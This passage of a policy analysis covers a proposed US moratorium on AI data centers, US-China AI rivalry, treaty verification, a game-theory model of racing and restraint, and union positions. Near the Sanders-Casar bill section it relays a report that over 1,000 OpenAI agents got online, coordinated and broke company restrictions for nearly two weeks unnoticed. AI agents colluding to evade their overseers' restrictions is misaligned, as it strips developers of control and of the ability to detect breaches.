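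The makers of high-bandwidth memory would lose their main customers too, and Huawei needs this memory. South Korean companies would have a strong reason to press for permission to sell it to China, and more of it would be available to smugglers. The China argument is therefore stronger against a moratorium of many years than it looks from the computing ratio alone. A moratorium of several months would do much less harm, because Nvidia and its suppliers could expect their customers to return.

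### The cost of a halt at home

On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in late November 2026, Sanders was asked about a claim that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would put the country into an immediate recession. *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes his reply: "Maybe they should have thought about that before" putting so much money into a technology that its own makers call dangerous. He said he was "more than aware" of how much the American economy depends on AI, and added, "Reap what you sow."

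Bolt (2026), in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, treated this as a confession. Sanders did not predict a recession, but he did not dispute the prediction. His answer about blame also overlooked the people who would suffer most. AI executives made the investments, but many of the people who lost their jobs in a recession would have had no say in them. His answer is therefore inadequate for critics who object to AI because it harms workers.

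The size of the loss is uncertain. The American economy produces somewhat more than $30 trillion a year, so if most of the nearly $1 trillion in annual AI spending is American, that spending equals around 3 percent of the economy. The direct loss of output would be smaller, because much of the money buys imported chips, which do not count toward American output. The indirect losses could be larger. Lenders would have claims on half-finished buildings, stock prices would fall, and households that felt poorer would spend less.

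Sanders's supporters could reply that the boom may end badly anyway. Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN that the only question was whether there would be "a soft recession or something more dramatic". If he is right, a moratorium would make some of the losses happen sooner. But it could also make them worse, because construction slows gradually in a falling market and the most promising projects continue, while the act would stop every project on the same day.

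A recession would not in itself give China the lead in AI, but it could make the lead harder to recover. Construction crews would find other work and suppliers would close factories. Investors who had lost money might demand higher returns before paying for another data center. Recent buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). American builders may be faster, but Congress could not restore lost capacity simply by repealing the act.

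### What DeepSeek's model does and does not show

The computing comparison matters less if good AI needs few chips. The best-known evidence is DeepSeek's R1, which appeared in January 2025 and rivaled some of the best American models at reasoning. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3. In its technical report, the company said that V3's final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months, which would cost $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure left out the cost of earlier research, failed experiments, and buying the chips.

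Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first export controls on sales to China. Its connections between chips were slower than the H100's, but its arithmetic performance was about the same. China bought about 116,000 H800s before Washington banned their sale there in October 2023, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek's training run used fewer than 2 percent as many. This shows that a skilled team could come close to the frontier with a small cluster and make up for weaker hardware with clever engineering.

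DeepSeek's success does not show that computing power had stopped mattering. American companies had already shown that such models were possible, and it is usually cheaper to follow than to go first. Because DeepSeek published its methods, companies with many more chips could use them too. Running a model for millions of customers also takes far more computing than one training run. American developers have built efficient models as well. According to Stanford's index, the American model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

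Chinese companies have since used much larger clusters. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible. If the claim is true, Meituan's cluster had about 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek's, although each chip was probably less powerful. Moonshot expected to release major models less often without overseas computing, which suggests that Chinese developers are still short of computing power.

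Both sides can cite DeepSeek, but doing so weakens other parts of their arguments. A critic of data centers can say that American companies could keep improving their models without new ones. If that is right, the American advantage in chips gives less protection against China, so the critic cannot also rely on the full seven-to-one ratio. If supporters of the China argument say DeepSeek proved that China can catch up with few chips, they weaken their own claim that a halt to data center construction would be disastrous.

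### A pause on frontier AI

The act would not stop AI development, although Sanders's office called the moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Companies could still train new models on the chips they already had. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading labs, so those labs could also take over more of the existing supply. If they use half of what is available to them, for example, they could double their share before running out, which would allow about nine months of normal expansion at the recent worldwide growth rate.

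A pause on frontier AI would instead let companies keep building data centers but not use them to train more capable models. During the pause, the seven-to-one advantage in chips would not help preserve the American lead. If Chinese developers kept their recent pace, they would match the best American models in about six to nine months. A three-month pause would use up a third to a half of that lead, and a year-long pause would probably use up all of it.

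Chinese developers might not keep that pace. They train partly on the outputs of American models, and during an American pause they would have nothing better to copy. They have also had American results to aim for since 2023, and nobody knows how fast they would advance without those results. China may find it easier to match the paused American models than to move far beyond them. But if AI is already speeding up AI research, the first Chinese lab to catch up could use its own model to pull ahead.

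The United States would at least be in a good position to resume. If construction continued during a pause in training, American companies would return with more chips than before, and with several times as many as their Chinese rivals. Combining the pause with a moratorium on construction would remove this advantage. A short pause alone would likely take a few months off the American lead, and the country could probably regain them. The effect of a long pause would depend mainly on whether China stopped as well.

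## Whether the two countries could agree on limits

The United States would lose little of its lead by pausing if China paused too. The China argument therefore depends on its last premise, that no reliable agreement could bind both countries. Since the spring of 2026, Sanders and his allies have devoted much of their effort to attacking that premise.

Limits depend on China to different degrees. The United States can adopt a unilateral limit whatever China does. A conditional limit starts or continues only if China accepts a matching one, so if China refuses, the United States loses at most the time it spent waiting for an answer. Under a jointly verified limit, both countries also let somebody check that they are complying. The Moratorium Act is unilateral, although its export ban exempts countries with comparable laws. On September 23, 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping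 in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators wrote to him asking for limits with "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS, an Indian news agency, reported in *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause.

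### Sanders's panel and the call for a treaty

Sanders held a public discussion of AI's dangers at the Capitol on April 29, 2026. Two of his four guests, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, spoke from Beijing. Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng is a member of that committee and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. The other two guests were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who organized a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

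Zeng came closest to Sanders's position. He said that nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe, and that the world was not ready for it, according to the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, from Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. But he hoped people might one day build a "super altruistic" AI, which suggests he wants a delay more than a permanent ban.

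Xue asked for less. He wanted the two countries to look for "safe zones" where their interests overlap, and he named safety as one because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists some of what he had in mind, including joint work on safety technology, mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risks. None of this would stop anyone from building a more powerful model. The two men also can't commit their government to anything. Their presence is weak evidence that Beijing would negotiate, and almost no evidence of which limits it would accept.

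Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders before the event for asking foreigners to advise Americans on AI regulation. He argued that the greater danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). That defends inviting Chinese scientists but doesn't answer Bessent's point about standards. A better reply is that an American standard would not bind Chinese laboratories unless China accepted it, so even Bessent's goal requires some agreement.

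Krueger said people usually responded to his warnings by saying that China would keep going, which he called part of a "myth of inevitability". He said nobody could convince him that the US government had ever gone to China, told it that AI could kill everyone and proposed that both countries stop. He was probably right, but that would mean only that China's willingness to agree has not been tested, not that China would agree.

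On May 11, shortly before Trump visited Beijing, Sanders released *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He asked the U.S. and Chinese leaders to let scientists share technical information and draw up "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior. He also asked for progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, and cited Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control talks as proof that enemies can negotiate.

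### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the word suggests, since most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI. The second part of the definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

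In May, Sanders had wanted a treaty against a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". China could accept that wording much more easily than the bill's wording, which would ban the general-purpose systems that DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to build.

The bill would pause advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written rules for ending the pause. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, Roll Call reported. People who broke the ban or evaded the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. The bill would also require the United States to pursue international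 agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use policies such as export controls.

Neither the ban nor the pause waits for those agreements. Casar says this is because he distrusts voluntary commitments. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. It also reports that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

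The best argument for not waiting for a treaty is that treaties take years, and an American laboratory could lose control of its own system next year whether or not China has signed one. But a new department could easily need more than a year to write its rules, and the American lead is about six to nine months, so the pause could use up the whole lead before negotiators had agreed on an agenda.

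### A game with two players

Whether an agreement could hold depends partly on what each country would gain by breaking it. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. The numbers are invented, but they reflect what many people who make the China argument believe.

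Suppose that if China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same comparison to AI companies. A treaty without enforcement would not help, because each country would still do better by breaking it.

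The example can also include the danger that people lose control of AI, which would hurt both countries no matter which one built it. The expected loss is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. We assume this loss is 1.5 for each country if one of them races and 2 if both do.

| United States | China | Payoffs without the shared loss (US, China) | Payoffs with the shared loss (US, China) |
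|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4, 0 | 2.5, −1.5 |
| Restrains | Races | 0, 4 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Racing against a restrained rival now brings a country 2.5, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back, so joint restraint is stable because neither gains by breaking the agreement alone. Joint racing is also stable, because a country that holds back against a racer gets −1.5, while racing too would bring it −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. With these numbers, each country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. At even odds, racing and restraint are both worth 0.75 on average. The remaining obstacle is distrust, some of which inspectors can reduce.

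Joint restraint becomes stable once a single racer's expected loss exceeds 1, the extra amount it gains by racing alone. Holding back becomes the best response to a racing rival only if a second racer would add more than 1 to the expected loss. In the table, a second racer adds 0.5.

Most people who make the China argument put the loss below the first of these points. Trump, who called the threat a hoax, would put it near zero. Others doubt that China values joint restraint at anywhere near 3. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, said the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in technology rather than coexistence.

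Left-wing critics who want superintelligence banned think the loss is much larger. Krueger put the risk of disaster above 50 percent if governments did nothing. If the loss from a catastrophe is 3, the whole value of joint restraint, a 50 percent chance of it gives the expected loss of 1.5. At a 10 percent chance, the loss from a catastrophe would have to exceed 10 for joint restraint to be stable, which is still reasonable if catastrophe means human extinction. The two sides disagree about how extinction compares with Chinese domination and about how likely each is, so better forecasts would settle only part of the dispute.

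In a Senate speech in December, Sanders admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Someone who fears Beijing more than AI could give the same reason for racing.

Tegmark denies that there is a prize. He told the panel that the first country to build superintelligence would only be the first to lose control of it. If so, the payoff for racing alone is not 4, and a government that understood this would hold back even without a treaty. But both governments have to believe it, and each has to know that the other does. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026), Khanna has asked American intelligence agencies how well Xi and the Party understand catastrophic AI risks. The answer would help show what payoffs China assigns to the game's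 outcomes.

China's government may want superintelligence less than Americans assume. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. A government that doesn't want superintelligence much would lose little by giving it up, though the heads of China's leading AI companies would object.

Casar's willingness to go first makes the most sense if American racing is more dangerous than Chinese racing. American laboratories are ahead, and Chinese ones partly copy them. Suppose the expected loss were only 0.5 if China raced alone, but still 2 if both countries raced. With China racing, the United States would get −0.5 by holding back and −1 by racing, so it should hold back even if China didn't. But China would get 3.5 by racing alone, more than it would get from joint restraint, so it would have no reason to sign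 a treaty. The benefit to Americans of holding back would also shrink as Chinese laboratories reached the frontier by themselves.

### What inspectors could check

Inspections can make an agreement hold even if the danger from AI is small. In the original game, a country that secretly breaks a treaty gets 4. If inspectors catch it early and the other country then starts racing too, it gets only 1. When the probability of being caught this way is *q*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from complying whenever *q* is more than one third. Inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating, provided they reported the rest in time for the other country to respond.

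The largest data centers are the easiest to check. They draw hundreds of megawatts, and satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors could also count advanced chips as they leave the factory, because so few companies make them. The chips already in China are harder to track, because nobody has a list of where the smuggled ones are. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the smuggled chips would fill about 140 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3, and each cluster would need only about 3 megawatts, including cooling. But V3 is two years old, and a limit on only the largest training runs would be much easier to verify than one meant to stop every model like V3.

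Inspectors who found the chips still wouldn't know what they were being used for, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The inspectors would have to see records of the work and perhaps repeat samples of it. Companies would worry about their trade secrets, and both governments would worry about spies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The limits on scale are more practical than the limits on research, because a better algorithm may fit on a few pages and satellites can't detect it.

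Testing finished models is easier. British and American government testers have already measured the abilities of Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission. They can't do this with a model that a company keeps to itself. The American testers also have problems. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, reports Khanna's complaint in August that the American testing center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

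Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has gone furthest in asking for verification. He wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", and on September 23 he held a virtual hearing on what the committee's Democrats called a "binding, enforceable, and verifiable" agreement. He has proposed that leading scientists from both countries develop the verification technology together. He also wants American intelligence agencies to get better at monitoring Chinese laboratories, which would provide a check that doesn't depend on Beijing's consent.

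According to IANS, Khanna asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join American companies in slowing development, and none replied by his deadline of September 22. He then asked whether they would join the working groups and permit independent inspections, and told them that every refusal strengthened the case for a treaty between governments. Their silence is poor evidence for that case or for a skeptic's view that China won't cooperate, because a Chinese company could hardly open its laboratories to foreigners without its government's approval.

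### The nuclear precedent

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 is the arms control agreement that best supports Sanders's case. It eliminated their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side let the other's inspectors count missiles at its bases and keep a permanent watch outside one of its factories. As Tegmark told the panel, the two leaders did not trust each other, but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war.

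An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a missile treaty because AI has many uses and can be copied onto a hard drive. When the superpowers gave up missiles, they also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither depended on the other's honesty to survive. A country that gave up superintelligence might have nothing comparable to fall back on if its rival cheated.

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water may be a better model. Governments could detect such tests from far away. The treaty left out underground tests largely because governments couldn't agree on inspections. An AI treaty designed the same way would cover the biggest training sites and leave small experiments alone.

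The test ban also gives some support to going first. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back too, and within two months he had a treaty. Congress could similarly pause AI development for three months and extend the pause only if China matched it. If China refused, the United States would lose a third to a half of its lead. That is a lot, but less than it could lose under the open-ended pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. But Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and waited about a year and a half for the United States to join him, and it never did.

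### Proposals from the AI companies

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty in his September essay. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A still harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared this to Cold War caps on missile numbers, which reduced the possible destruction but left each country with its deterrent.

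People who make the China argument would probably accept a speed limit more readily than a ban, because both countries would keep advancing and the leader could stay ahead. It would do little to satisfy Sanders, because it would only delay superintelligence.

Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges, laptops and much the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Treaty inspectors would need similar access. But a company that welcomes American evaluators might not admit Chinese ones, so the inspectors might have to come from a neutral country.

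In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for help in developing tools to control the pace of AI development, a smaller request than a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks these tools and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Even a defender of the China argument could accept the request, because having the tools would not oblige anyone to use them.

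Choosing what to measure is difficult. On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that the score misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. American companies share a language and a legal system but have not yet agreed on a measure, which a treaty with China would also need.

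Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of second thoughts. That overstates the case, given what Zeng said in April, but the Chinese companies' silence toward Khanna is consistent with it. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit them. The companies' own account of competition explains why they might hesitate even if they were sincere.

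### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Nothing the two governments have put in writing goes as far as even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list. Before the talks in September, the Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, warned against expecting a treaty from them but argued that it would be "far more foolish" not to find out whether China would discuss slowing down.

Bessent, who had objected in April to hearing from Chinese scientists, made the first concrete proposal on September 20, when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and suggested a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November.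 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs and described the Chinese statement as one page with few details.

A channel for reporting incidents could help build trust, though it wouldn't limit anything itself. If American intelligence already knew about an accident at a Chinese laboratory, Washington could check whether Beijing reported it honestly. China could test the United States in the same way. The channel will work only if companies tell their governments about incidents promptly, which a company can't do if it takes nearly two weeks to notice a breach.

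Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not explain what those were, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement.

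Unwritten understandings leave each government free to decide what it promised. "Human control" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. In 2024 Biden and Xi had at least put on record that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was a more specific promise, though it also came without inspections. The Shenzhen understandings don't show that either country would slow down, but they do show that both leaders find it useful to talk about limits, which gives Sanders a better answer to people who say that China will not discuss the subject.

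### Whether China would cheat or play for time

China has a stronger motive to cheat than the United States because it is behind. A treaty that froze both countries where they are would leave it in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept this permanently. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint in 1946, when it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. A country that is behind might refuse to sign a treaty, or sign it and continue development in secret.

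A Chinese violation of a treaty would also be harder to detect than an American one. Unhappy employees of American AI companies resign in public and talk to reporters, but a Chinese engineer who revealed a secret laboratory could go to prison, and no independent Chinese newspaper could print the story. In practice, the same treaty would therefore constrain the United States more than China.

Negotiations can also give the weaker side time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they tried to agree on a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing and carried out dozens of tests within a few months. It must have been preparing them while the others waited. If American companies paused during talks over AI, Chinese companies could use the delay to catch up.

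China also has reasons for distrust. The United States has about seven times as much computing power, so it could advance faster if it broke the agreement. It also left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after a change of president, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Beijing would have to consider what the next American president might do, and Trump's rejection of international control of AI at the UN will not have reassured it.

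A large secret program would also bring China only a limited gain if inspectors found it within a few months. Three months at China's normal pace would close about three months of a six-to-nine-month gap. The program would probably advance more slowly, because it could use only the chips China had hidden. American companies would still have their own chips and could start again.

Loose inspections would not be good enough if AI can rapidly improve itself, because a hidden laboratory might gain a decisive lead, or lose control of its system, before anyone found it. People who most fear superintelligence therefore need the strictest inspections. A critic who expects slower progress can accept looser ones, but also has less reason to want a treaty.

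The United States can avoid holding back alone by starting its limits only when inspectors are in place. Beijing would then gain nothing by dragging out the talks, but American laboratories would keep racing until then, which Casar considers too dangerous. Nobody has found a way to avoid both risks, though a short conditional pause would reduce them.

Salib proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China's progress unless China accepts a mutual deal. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which works to persuade conservatives. He likewise told Axios, in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, that Americans must negotiate "from a position of strength". He has called for a verifiable agreement but did not endorse the Sanders-Casar ban.

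Export controls are the obvious source of that strength, and the left is divided over them. The Sanders-Casar bill would use them to prevent superintelligence abroad. CodePink's approach of treating China as a partner suggests lifting them, which would give away the main thing the United States could offer in exchange for inspections. China might well want chips in return for an agreement. But selling them would shrink the lead that allows the United States to wait for an answer.

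## Why labor unions disagree about the China argument

American unions agree that employers should bargain over AI at work and that software shouldn't fire workers or spy on them. They disagree about whether data center construction should stop, largely because their members do different jobs. "One loses, the other might gain," the labor scholar Arthur Wheaton told Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*.

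Construction unions benefit from the AI boom because their electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers are earning wages now by building the data centers. Nurses and flight attendants encounter AI as a tool managers can use to monitor or replace them. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck. AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution from the public employees' union, accuses officials of using AI as an excuse to cut jobs.

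Members' work only partly explains why unions disagree. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) does not support a data center moratorium, but its affiliate for university professors does.

### What the building trades stand to lose

In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) sent its roughly 900,000 members a memo urging them to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction. Bans "would eliminate critical opportunities for union workers", the union wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Electricians have the most at stake. Electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a typical data center, according to IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026).

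Some local unions now depend on data center construction. Dorsey Hager, a building trades official in Columbus, Ohio, estimated that it took up at least 40 percent of members' hours there. Don Slaiman of IBEW Local 26, in the Washington, D.C., area, said the share in his local was at least half (Levy 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). Nationally, data centers made up only 2.3 percent of construction spending in April, so a moratorium would badly hurt some locals but have little effect on much of the industry.

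Other construction work is also scarce. Erlich (2026), a former carpenters' union leader, writes in *Construction's Data Center Gamble* that private construction spending peaked in the summer of 2024 and that spending on offices, factories and shops has been falling, while data center construction tripled over the same two years. Erlich explains that construction workers usually face a layoff when a project ends, but a data center can keep them at one site for months or years, with enough overtime to earn six figures. The hours they work also fund the union's training, health and retirement plans.

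Critics often object that the jobs are temporary. Jason Shedlock, who heads Maine's building trades council, replied that construction "is about a string of temporary jobs". Slaiman disputes that the jobs are temporary. He told NPR that his union has contracts extending years ahead and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment (Hsu, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*).

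Some members don't share their leaders' enthusiasm. *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (Labor Notes, 2026) draws on interviews with members of nine locals that were building data centers. A steward at an Amazon site near Silicon Valley described 58-hour weeks with crews crowded together. An apprentice in Columbus said her site had almost no experienced electricians to train her. Both used pseudonyms because union officers don't want members to criticize the projects publicly. Nine locals are a small sample, but if members need pseudonyms to complain, their turnout at council meetings is a poor measure of what they think.

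Levy reports that the building trades have also taken up the talking point that America is in a critical national security race with China. Their leaders' statements tend to be vaguer. Nettie Stuckey, an IBEW strategist, told members that the United States "should be a leader in the emerging AI technology". Sean McGarvey, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions, said much the same in June at the groundbreaking for an OpenAI and Oracle data center in Michigan, according to Truthout (2026).

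Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, didn't mention China when he wrote to a congressman who had supported a national moratorium. His letter defended data centers as a source of stable jobs and as the infrastructure behind phones, banks and hospitals (McManus 2026). For the trades, then, China is an extra argument, because their members would depend on data center work even if Sanders persuaded them that Beijing wasn't racing. Hager estimates that data centers provide about two-fifths of the hours that building trades members work in Columbus, and a moratorium would put that work at risk.

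### "Still be getting built"

McManus has used a different argument that closely resembles the futility version of the China argument. He told Levy that if his union refused the work because it thought data centers were wrong for America, "the data centers would still be getting built." The China argument is the same reasoning applied to a country, and in both arguments holding back only changes who does the building.

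Other union leaders make this claim about states. Slaiman argued in *The New York Times* that if unions "reflexively say no", the jobs will move to states with weaker unions. In New York, Marzullo, who runs an IBEW local, told lawmakers that a proposed moratorium would send union jobs elsewhere.

McManus is probably right that a boycott by his union alone wouldn't stop the projects, because builders could hire non-union workers. Only about 11 percent of construction workers belong to a union. On commercial projects the share is roughly a third, and a contractors' association told Levy that data centers probably resemble those projects. Construction Executive's *Data Center Debate* (2026) reports that one in eight members of Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group with many non-union firms, already builds data centers.

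Replacing union workers would be slow, though. McManus says his members work on more than 90 percent of the country's data centers, which suggests that few builders manage without them, but their share of the pipework may be smaller. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that each megawatt of new data center capacity takes about five person-years of skilled labor. The Michigan site McGarvey helped to open is planned at 1.4 gigawatts, so it would need about 7,000 person-years. Technology companies are already paying to train electricians and pipefitters because they can't find enough of them. If several trades refused to work at once, they could delay many projects, and investors lose a lot of money on a half-finished data center.

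Unions have even more power over legislation. In Maine, they supported a bill to study restrictions on data centers but withdrew their support when lawmakers added a temporary ban, which the governor then vetoed. Their opposition also helped defeat bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026). In several states, organized labor is one reason that data centers are still being built, although McManus said that they were "not stopping because of organized labor".

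Competition with China differs from competition within the United States because no legislature can bind both countries. A union that fears losing work to a non-union contractor can ask for a law that binds both of them, and a state that fears losing projects to its neighbor can ask Congress for a law that binds all fifty states. At home, the futility argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a national limit to a local one. The United States and China would need a treaty and some way to enforce it.

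The building trades oppose national limits too. In September the IBEW, the pipefitters, the ironworkers and two other unions joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the group hopes to prevent moratoriums and is starting with campaigns in seven states. This suggests the unions think moratoriums could work. In their memo to members, they give a simpler reason for opposing a ban, which is that they would lose jobs.

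Local limits have also become harder for developers to avoid by building elsewhere. By early December, five states had suspended approvals for new data centers and some 700 cities and counties had passed bans or pauses, according to Labor Notes.

### The unions that stood with Sanders

Leaders of several large unions joined Sanders in April 2026 when he called for a moratorium and denounced "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, complained there that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits" and said the working class had to get its fair share. Critics who answer the China argument in terms of class make this same complaint.

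The main remedy Fain has pressed for is a 32-hour work week, which would let workers take the gains from automation as free time without requiring anyone to stop building AI. Those gains depend on the technology making workers more productive, so he has an interest in AI that works well. His union also can't ignore Chinese competition, since it has supported tariffs on Chinese cars. He could accept that America should stay ahead and still demand that employers share the gains.

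The unions at the event were less united than they looked. Bloomberg Law found that only the leaders of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown. The nurses' union has formally endorsed the Moratorium Act. Truthout also lists the flight attendants as backers, but their union had not formally endorsed the act by June. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said afterward that she had stood with Sanders without calling for a moratorium and that her union was "deferring to the AFL-CIO", the country's largest federation of unions. The AFT is also setting up an AI training center for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of its activists think the money has made it too accommodating.

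The nurses' support for a moratorium came after years of fighting AI inside hospitals. Some hospitals use software to calculate how many hours of nursing a patient needs, which affects how many nurses they put on a shift. Hsu reports that the union has made some hospitals negotiate over these systems but hasn't been able to end their use. Such results lead Kunkel (2026), in *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?*, to doubt that labor alone can control how companies use AI, since only about 10 percent of American workers, and under 6 percent in the private sector, belong to unions. She wants unions to join the people who oppose data centers for other reasons.

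That alliance makes the China argument harder for unions to avoid. A nurse who wants a limit on staffing software can ignore China, but once her union endorses a national halt to data center construction, it has to explain what happens if China keeps building. The halt would also do little about the software nurses already object to, since hospitals could keep running it in existing data centers.

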